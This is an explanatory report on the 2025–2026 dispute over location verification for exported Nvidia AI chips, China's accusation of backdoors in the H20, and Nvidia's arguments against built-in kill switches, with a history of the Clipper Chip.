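# Nvidia's objections to chip location verification and China's accusations of chip backdoors

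## The proposal to track exported chips and Huang's denial of smuggling, May to July 2025

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading processors for training and running artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling the most powerful of them to China. In 2025, members of the US Congress who believed that smugglers were taking these chips into China proposed that every exported AI chip come with a way to check where it is, known as location verification. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), cited the proposal when it summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. The CAC alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip had backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a device's normal security. Nvidia rejected the accusation and opposed building location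 verification into its chips.

### The export controls and the H20

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It sets performance thresholds for AI chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best data-centre chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS changed the thresholds to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its processing power per unit of area, so that the controls covered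 both substitutes. Nvidia then announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory.

The H20's memory made it worth buying, because running a trained AI model depends heavily on how quickly the chip can fetch data. The 2023 thresholds measured computation, so in early 2025 a Chinese company could buy H20s freely but needed the US government's permission to buy an A100, an H100, either of their slower versions or anything faster.

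That ended on 9 April, when the US government told Nvidia that exporting H20s to China now required a licence, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the earlier thresholds had not restricted. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the rule would last indefinitely. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a quarterly charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, compared with H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the same quarter.

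Washington reversed the restriction after three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it that the licences would be granted. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang also spoke about the news on Chinese state television. BIS approved the sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CAC summoned Nvidia after the US assurance but before this approval.

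### How a server can check where a chip is

Licences govern the first sale but do little about diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Smuggling is deliberate diversion. Supporters of tracking most often proposed ping-based location verification, which checks a chip's location using the time a message takes to travel.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that only it holds, and returns the result. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered and that nobody recorded the reply in advance. It also measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. No signal can outrun its medium, so the round trip sets a limit:

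distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Some radio links are faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. If a server in Singapore gets a reply that quickly, the chip cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan, off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km away.

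The reply time gives only a maximum distance, because congested networks, indirect cables and a slow processor can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves very little. Using several servers narrows the possible area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

*The Chip Security Act*, a July post by the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) in favour of the bill of that name, put the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles and called this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". This overstates the precision, because half the readings are worse than the median, and 60 miles is more than the distance from Hong Kong to Shenzhen or from Singapore to Malaysia. An owner can also falsify an estimate of position more easily than an upper limit, by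 delaying some replies and not others.

Timing checks also have more basic limits. They identify neither the person using the chip nor the work it is doing, so a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia would pass every test. A chip that its owner has unplugged or cut off from the internet does not respond. Anyone who extracted the secret key could answer from a permitted country while the chip ran in a forbidden one. The Foundation for American Innovation conceded that checks in software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) are easier to fake than checks built into the hardware. But it replied that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

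Feasibility was less in doubt. The foundation noted that a small team had demonstrated the method on an H100 after a few weeks' work with off-the-shelf software. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). In the same article, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made what is probably the best case for such a coarse tool. He said that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate, and that location checks would let it set aside those that were very likely still in place and look into the rest.

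### From Foster's plan to the Chip Security Act

That Reuters article, of 5 May 2025, was about a plan by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. Foster wanted the Commerce Department to write two sets of rules within six months, one for tracking chips to confirm that they were where their licences allowed, and one for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. He said that the start-up lock would be harder to build and that it was time to begin discussing both measures with chipmakers. Such a lock is close to a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely.

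The bill that reached Congress had no such lock. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. A nearly identical House version followed on 15 May, but only Cotton's text gave the Secretary of Defense a part in the later studies. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House bill. His co-leads were Foster and the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Four more members, two from each party, co-sponsored the House bill.

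The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, before they are exported or transferred abroad. The mechanisms would have to verify location and could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, provided the technique was already feasible when the law took effect. Within the same 180 days, licence holders would also become required to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was not at the location named in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill does not specify how often location must be checked or whether a chip that stops responding counts as credible information.

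Under the bill's May text, companies would run the routine checks, but the Secretary could also verify locations directly and keep a register of every covered chip, with its location and current user. Supporters have played down the government's role. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are.

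The bill may not have covered the H20, the chip over which the CAC would summon Nvidia. Its definition of a covered chip relies on the export classifications that BIS ties to its performance thresholds. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below those thresholds, and the April restriction came as a notice to the company.

The bill left open the possibility of disabling chips, which was Foster's second goal. It ordered the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary judged any of them appropriate, the department had to make them compulsory within two more years. The Foundation for American Innovation warned on 18 July that opponents might misrepresent the bill as a call for kill switches or geofencing, which confines a device to a permitted area, when it did "nothing of the kind".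 That was accurate about the bill's immediate requirement but overlooked the study. The study also had to consider whether each mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities, a risk that became Nvidia's main objection in August.

The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem early. A draft substitute for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with a heading dated 15 July, states that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location hardware on the chip. The draft also extends the deadline from 180 days to one year. It names acceptable methods, including on-site audits and ping-based checks, and seems to drop the modification of illegally acquired chips from the study. Under the new clause, the Secretary has no duty to require kill switches, but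 the clause does not forbid them. If the heading gives the true date of the wording, the drafters wrote the clause 16 days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so China's accusation cannot have prompted the change.

The White House took a similar but more cautious position. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July and archived by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, advised the Commerce Department and two White House bodies to look into using location checks, including any that chips already supported, to keep advanced AI chips out of "countries of concern". The plan did not commit anyone to a requirement or specify a method or cost. According to TimesLIVE (2025), Foster told reporters that the plan "aligns closely" with the bill, and Cotton's office also welcomed the plan.

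### What Huang denied

Huang made his best-known statement on smuggling in Taipei on 17 May, two days after the House bill appeared. He had just accompanied President Trump to the Middle East, where the administration was opening the way for large chip sales, and he was arguing against export limits in general. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be putting it in a backpack, and that buyers who wanted to keep buying Nvidia products knew diversion was forbidden and "monitor themselves very carefully".

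Huang's argument that the systems are too heavy to smuggle is weak. It applies to the newest flagship, a cabinet with as many as 72 graphics processors, but the controls had covered much smaller products since 2022. Heavy freight can also be shipped under false papers.

By then there was also public evidence of smuggling, though its quality was uneven. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that Reuters said "may have contained Nvidia chips". The article added that Reuters and other news organisations had documented a continuing flow of controlled chips into China. In April the House Select Committee on China had published a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models rivalled American ones. The Congressional Research Service cites the report for the complaint that Nvidia had failed to stop China from getting around the controls through third countries.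 DeepSeek's possession of Nvidia chips that are now banned does not by itself show smuggling, because the company used the H800, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until late 2023.

Nvidia's large sales through Singapore prove even less. Fortune (2025) reported in August that billings there had risen 80% to $10.1 billion in a quarter. But Nvidia said in its filing that the goods almost always ship elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there.

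Supporters of the bill described far more smuggling than appeared in any court case. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Any estimate of a hidden trade is uncertain, but the group also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who called smuggling to China "just a fact" and feared that his office was catching only a small part of it.

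The Foundation for American Innovation took Huang's statement as a denial that any smuggling was happening. Taken literally, it meant that no one had evidence of diversion, which was false when he said it, because criminal charges and press investigations are evidence, even if they are not proof. The most charitable reading is that Nvidia itself knew of no diversion, which fits his remarks about trusted customers. But Nvidia also maintained that it could not track its products after sale, so its own lack of evidence was weak evidence that no diversion had occurred. The bill was meant to address this gap, and *To Track or Not to Track* (The Wire China, 2025) summed up the proposal as a "Prove it" reply to Huang.

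Later prosecutions contradicted Huang's broad denial of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The department said Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, the month Huang spoke. The guilty pleas do not show that Nvidia knew about the smuggling. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar cited another indictment to press for the bill, though an indictment is only an allegation.

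Huang's trust in self-policing did not last either. Back in Taipei a year later, he publicly urged Super Micro, a long-standing maker of Nvidia-based servers, to tighten its export compliance. His remarks followed American and Taiwanese cases over diverted Nvidia hardware (Techstrong IT, 2026).

Huang's other much-quoted claim of 2025, about China's armed forces, came in an interview that CNN (2025) broadcast on 13 July, the day before Nvidia announced the return of the H20. Fareed Zakaria asked whether selling China the best American chips would supercharge its military's weapons. "We don't have to worry about that," Huang replied. He said the two countries' militaries would not build on each other's technology because they "simply can't rely on it" when the other side could restrict it at any time. He added that China already had plenty of supercomputers of its own.

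This is plausible as a judgement about long-term dependence, since a military would not want a weapons programme that needs a rival's spare parts. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because a chip already in a Chinese laboratory keeps working after Washington stops further shipments, unless someone can disable it remotely. A case later in July also contradicted the claim that the two militaries avoid each other's technology. The American firm Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design software to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, between 2015 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. The case shows that a Chinese military body bought American technology for years after the United States had blacklisted it, but it involved software, so it does not show that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips.

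## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20, from July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government had agreed to let the company sell the H20 in China again. The CAC's public notice was a few sentences long, included no test results and named no researcher. Assessing the accusation therefore depends on the notice's exact wording and on which American sources the CAC had in mind.

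### What the CAC alleged

*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, includes a full English translation of the CAC's statement. The CAC claimed that serious security issues in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that experts in the US AI field had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials.

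The translation in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), from the German technology news site heise, calls the technology "mature", as does *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua. In these closer translations, the CAC said that Nvidia knew how to track and disable chips, but not that it had built either technology into the H20. Some other English accounts made the claim stronger. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted a news report in which the American experts revealed that the chips "have location tracking". Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported the CAC as asserting that both technologies were built into the H20.

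The CAC cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials summon a company when they discover a significant risk, according to Geopolitechs. A summons is not normally a penalty, and the likely fines were trivial for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for failing to deal with a security flaw.

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it did not mention a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company about seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and other Chinese customers became wary of the company.

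### Where the claims came from

The CAC's statement about US lawmakers was accurate and evidently referred to the Chip Security Act. The White House had also proposed exploring location verification eight days before the summons. The CAC did not mention that Congress had not passed the bill, which may not have covered the H20 anyway.

The CAC's claim that security issues had recently come to light is harder to trace, because the agency did not identify any flaw. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign-made chips and devices might contain backdoors through which manufacturers could control them. However, the passages of the warning that Geopolitechs translated describe a general danger and do not mention Nvidia. The CAC was probably referring only to the tracking and shutdown technology that it went on to describe.

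Heise could not tell who the unnamed American experts were and knew of no confirmation of what they had supposedly said. The best match is the Reuters article of 5 May about Bill Foster's plan to track chips. Foster told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

This gives the CAC's claim about tracking some support. Foster was talking about existing hardware, and because the H20 is a modified H100, his remark probably applied to it too. But a chip with the necessary parts reports its location only if somebody also installs software that answers location checks and runs the servers that send them. Reuters noted that the technology was not yet widely used.

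The same article contradicts the CAC's claim that remote shutdown was a mature technology. In the article, Foster's start-up lock was still only an idea to discuss with chipmakers. If this article was the CAC's source, the regulator stretched a claim about tracking to cover shutdown as well.

In another argument reported by Asia Times, unnamed IT experts said Nvidia could locate its chips through its existing management software, since each chip has a unique serial number. They compared this to how Google tracks its chips, but the comparison is weak because Google tracks equipment in its own data centres. In a Chinese data centre, the operator runs the management software, so Nvidia would learn a chip's location only if the software also sent data back to the company.

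### Nvidia's denial and the missing evidence

Nvidia responded the same day. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that the company "does not have 'backdoors' in our chips" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. This answered the allegation about shutdown but not quite the one about tracking, since a chip can reveal its location without giving anyone control of it. In August, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which extended the denial to kill switches and spyware.

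The CAC does not appear to have published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Convincing evidence would be a finding that another laboratory could reproduce on its own chips. It might be an undocumented command that disables the H20, along with the firmware version that contains it, or a record of an H20 server contacting an outside address its operator had never configured. The evidence would also have to indicate intent, because an accidental flaw is a vulnerability, not a backdoor. The CAC's demand covered both vulnerabilities and backdoors, so an accidental flaw could have justified its questions without supporting the accusation of a backdoor.

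Chinese companies had been buying the H20 since late 2023, so engineers in China had plenty of time to examine it. The lack of any published finding of a backdoor therefore counts against the accusation, but not heavily, because a government that discovered one might keep it secret and hidden functions are hard to find. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data, which would make a backdoor technically possible. Another commentator cited a claim by Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, that someone could implant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested. At most, these arguments are reasons to think a backdoor could exist, and much the same is true of any complex chip.

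They also make it almost impossible for Nvidia to clear itself. Nvidia could let outside specialists inspect its designs and firmware, but a sceptic could still say that somebody had altered the chips in the factory. Nvidia does have a strong commercial reason not to install a backdoor. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under China's industry ministry, warned that customers around the world might abandon Nvidia's chips if the risk proved real, according to Macao News' *China demands security assurances from Nvidia over AI chip concerns*.

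### Why Beijing acted

People close to the CAC described a real security concern that the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), a commentary that drew on The Asia Group consultancy's advice to its clients. The commentary said the regulator wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. The May text of the Chip Security Act gave the fear of remote disabling some basis because it included a study of ways to disable chips. But the study concerned illegally acquired chips, and Nvidia was selling the H20 with Washington's approval.

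The timing makes security a less convincing explanation for the summons. The bill had been public since May and the H20 had been on sale for well over a year, yet the CAC acted only after Washington reopened sales. The CAC could reply that the question had become more urgent because Nvidia now expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips.

Chen put more weight on politics. He thought Beijing was mainly addressing a domestic audience and presenting itself as a buyer that could walk away from a bad deal. The summons came two days after US and Chinese officials finished trade talks in Sweden. The timing proves little, because the two governments had also met in London in June and almost any date that summer would have been close to some negotiation. Chen expected H20 sales to remain strong and noted that a summons often leads to no further action.

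Others saw the summons as an effort to help Chinese chipmakers, especially Huawei, whose Ascend processors compete with the H20. *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), an editorial in the state-run newspaper China Daily, made this case by citing American officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the United States wanted to keep China using its fourth-best chip. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that selling the H20 would deprive Huawei of market share that it could use to compete globally. The editorial argued that the summons showed Beijing had seen through this plan.

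The Chinese research firm ICwise also saw the CAC's action as a reminder to companies not to depend too heavily on one chip. Its note later disappeared, according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025).

A desire to protect Huawei best explains the timing of the summons, because the H20 threatened Huawei's sales only if Nvidia could ship it. This explanation also does not require anyone in Beijing to have found a backdoor. Still, this motive overlaps with security, because a government that fears a foreign supplier could switch off its computers has reason to want domestic ones.

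### From discouraging the H20 to rationing the H200

In August, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, ran a commentary entitled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" and called for "convincing security proofs". On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). Tech Edition described the account as relying on an American surveillance initiative from 1992 and the tracking bill. These are reasons to distrust Washington, but they are not evidence about the H20.

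Officials were also discouraging purchases privately. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August, reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The advice was strongest against using the H20 for government or national security work, which is consistent with a concern about security. But officials also asked Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

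That same month, Reuters reported that US officials had hidden trackers in some server shipments to catch any that were diverted to China. This showed that American authorities were willing to track hardware without the buyer's knowledge, which made Chinese suspicion more reasonable. But officials had added the trackers to particular shipments, and Nvidia had not built them into its chips, so the report did not support the CAC's allegation about the H20. If anything, the officials' use of trackers suggests they had no easy way to locate the chips without them.

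In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Chinese government then authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of them, in a decision reported in January 2026. But the terms were restrictive and the companies did not immediately place orders, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University. Beijing also considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. The commentators in the study still cited the backdoor allegation, along with fears that Washington would cut off supplies again and that Nvidia's software would lock Chinese developers in.

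The January authorisation produced few imports. In May 2026 Nvidia said that it had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China. In July, Chinese officials told several AI companies that they could buy limited numbers, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of computing power while domestic chipmakers caught up.

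These conditions suggest that industrial policy had become the main consideration. Beijing still cited cybersecurity as a reason for caution, but the reported terms concerned quantity and need and did not include a security test. Limiting the number of chips would reduce the damage from a remote shutdown, so security may still have been a motive. The policy is harder to explain if Beijing believed it knew of a backdoor in the chips.

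By August 2026 the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had US permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. It also reported that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why it had stopped.

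On the same day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the United States over new American rules, not over tracking. The rules were meant to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

Almost two weeks later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own. Neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported the plan. Beijing does not appear to have responded publicly by early December.

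## Nvidia's case against built-in controls and the replies to it, from August 2025

Nvidia answered its critics on 5 August 2025, five days after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned it, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, came out in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Officials in Beijing said they feared that Nvidia's chips already had hidden controls, while some lawmakers in Washington wanted to add controls. Reber responded to both by writing that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders could not easily check his denial that the chips have them. His claim that they should not is a policy argument, and some of its premises are much stronger than others.

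### Why Reber opposed kill switches

Reber began with the many uses of Nvidia's processors, from medical scanners and air-traffic radar to casino machines. He argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure for all of them. Security engineers normally rely on "defence in depth", several layers of safeguards, so that breaking one does not break the whole system. A kill switch in the hardware would sit beneath those layers, and anyone who learned to operate it could bypass them.

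Reber also assumed that attackers would learn to use such controls, which he called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a reasonable assumption, because the ability to shut down every chip of one type would be worth years of effort to a hostile government. He called the kill switch a permanent flaw because owners could not remove it.

He next argued that companies should fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and cited Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry had worked together to eliminate. The example does not prove much, because engineers had introduced those flaws by accident and nobody wanted to keep them. Legislators want chip controls for a purpose, so the question is whether the benefit justifies the risk.

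Finally, Reber rejected the comparison with "find my phone" and "remote wipe", because phone owners choose and control those features. He said a kill switch was like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

This is a strong case against remote disabling, but the list of endangered machines exaggerates the scope of the legislation in Congress. From July 2025, the drafts of the Chip Security Act did not require security mechanisms on chips sold for purposes other than AI data centres, which would exclude most scanners and casino machines.

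### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical evidence was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in April 1993. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounted its history in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1992 AT&T had announced a device for encrypting telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper Chip as an alternative that would let police decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it and promised to buy a significant number of the new devices.

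The scheme was called key escrow because the government kept copies of the keys. Every chip had a permanent "unit key", and two federal agencies each held a share of it. For each call, the two phones set up a new session key, which encrypted the conversation. The chips also exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). A "family key", common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.

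Police who had tapped the line would use the family key to open the block and read the serial number. They would take that number to the two agencies, combine the two shares into the unit key, and use it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Callers could not leave out the block, because the receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short, since about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A caller could try random blocks on their own chip until one passed, then send it. The encryption would work normally, but police would find meaningless bits in place of the session key. A basic operation on Blaze's prototype card took about 38 milliseconds, so the search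 would take about 40 minutes. That is too slow for starting a phone call but not for encrypting a file.

This flaw let callers block the government's access to their calls and gave nobody a new way to listen in. Later accounts have misdescribed it. Reber wrote that it could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that criticised the Chip Security Act, wrote that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The two agencies' store of keys was a better reason for alarm, since a thief who obtained it could have decrypted intercepted calls. Critics warned of this at the time, but Clipper never became popular enough to test their warning.

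The US standards agency replied to Blaze that the design had met its basic objective, and described private use as "strictly voluntary" (NIST 1994). Few people chose to use it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product, which cost over $1,000, and the government had abandoned Clipper by 1998. Distrust of the government's keys and of the secret cipher surely hurt sales, as Reber suggested. But Clipper also required expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming practical, so its failure does not show how much damage distrust did on its own.

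Like Clipper, a location check depends on a secret key inside the chip and serves a government's purpose more than the owner's. Both plans also offered easier exports as a reward. American companies could export Clipper products freely while other strong encryption needed a special licence. The Chip Security Act's sponsors wrote that security mechanisms might allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments.

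The government's copy of a Clipper key, however, could reveal what people had said. In a ping-based check, the chip uses its key only to sign a random number, and the server needs only the matching public key to verify the signature. Someone who stole the secret key could impersonate the chip but could not use the location check to read its data. Clipper is more useful as a warning about evasion, because Blaze used the device's ordinary interface to defeat a safeguard meant to constrain its own user. A smuggler would attack a location check from much the same position.

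### What carries over to a location check

Reber did not mention location verification or the Chip Security Act. He came closest with "find my phone", which he discussed only as a supposed model for a kill switch. Tom's Hardware nevertheless presented the post as an appeal to drop both tracking and disabling features in hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out that a location check based on timing needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

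Most of Reber's reasons do not apply to such a check. A signed, timed reply cannot switch a chip off, so an attacker who interfered with it could make the chip seem to be missing but could not stop it working. Engineers can update a check that runs in software, so it need not be a permanent flaw. Nvidia could also publish exactly how the check works, so it would not be secret.

Reber's point about consent does apply to the bill. He exempted "optional software features, controlled by the user" from his criticism. The bill would give exporters no choice about securing their chips, although later drafts would let some use inspections instead of software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted Reber's exemption against Nvidia in defence of the bill, but left out the word "optional".

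The fund also promised that the chip's owner would control the location software. This would partly answer Reber's objection, but it would weaken the check, which has to catch the owners of smuggled chips. Software that the owner cannot alter is more reliable, but it is also more like the controls Reber opposed. A harmless, documented check is still very different from a backdoor, but supporters cannot promise buyers full control of the software and also promise Congress that it will expose dishonest buyers.

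### The clause on kill switches

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, answered the objection about kill switches by quoting a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, such as a kill switch.

The Senate bill and the House text of May 2025 lacked the clause. The earliest known version is in the July draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), although its file is stamped 28 August. The clause also appears, in the wording the fund quoted, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a 29 August draft addition to the annual defence bill. That draft no longer listed the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

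The drafters had therefore written the clause by the end of August, and probably three weeks before Nvidia's post. If the July date is right, Reber's arguments cannot have prompted the clause. But the bills formally before Congress on 5 August still contained the study and lacked the clause, so he had reason to worry about kill switches.

The fund overstated the protection when it said the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause covers mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but it does not mention backdoors or spyware. More importantly, it does not stop the Secretary of Commerce from requiring a kill switch. The August draft still ordered a study of ways to prevent unauthorised use and required the Secretary to mandate any enhancements it identified. A future Secretary could try to use that power to restrict how chips work.

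The clause survived the debate of summer 2025. On 25 March 2026, FDD Action (2026), a group lobbying for the bill, listed a similar protection among the bill's provisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the next day, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, kept the clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), but his text now disclaimed only mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The added "meaningfully" seems to allow for a mechanism that weakens security slightly.

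### Whether location checks add security risks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was mainly concerned about that possibility. Code that answers messages from outside gives attackers another place to look for flaws, which security specialists call a larger attack surface. The center noted that American and allied customers would use the same chips. A spy who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate military and government systems, or to break in and disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years.

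The center's most alarming scenario relied on the study of modifying chips and on proposals that two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had published in January 2024. Under one RAND proposal, a chip would do a limited amount of processing before its user had to renew a licence. An attacker could abuse the chip's built-in mechanism for stopping work. A chip that only signs random numbers has no such mechanism, so an attacker would need a further flaw to get from the location software to something more powerful.

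The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, a feature that major cloud providers use. It said adding location checks to this system through a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may be true, but the update could still introduce vulnerabilities in software.

This objection therefore still holds, but how serious it is depends on the design. A small program that accepts a fixed-length number and returns a signature offers little to attack, while firmware that has wide control over the chip and accepts remote commands would offer much more. The center's other complaint, that the mechanisms would need extra components and power and therefore slow AI development, is weaker. It makes sense for new hardware, but an occasional signed reply would take almost no computing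 power.

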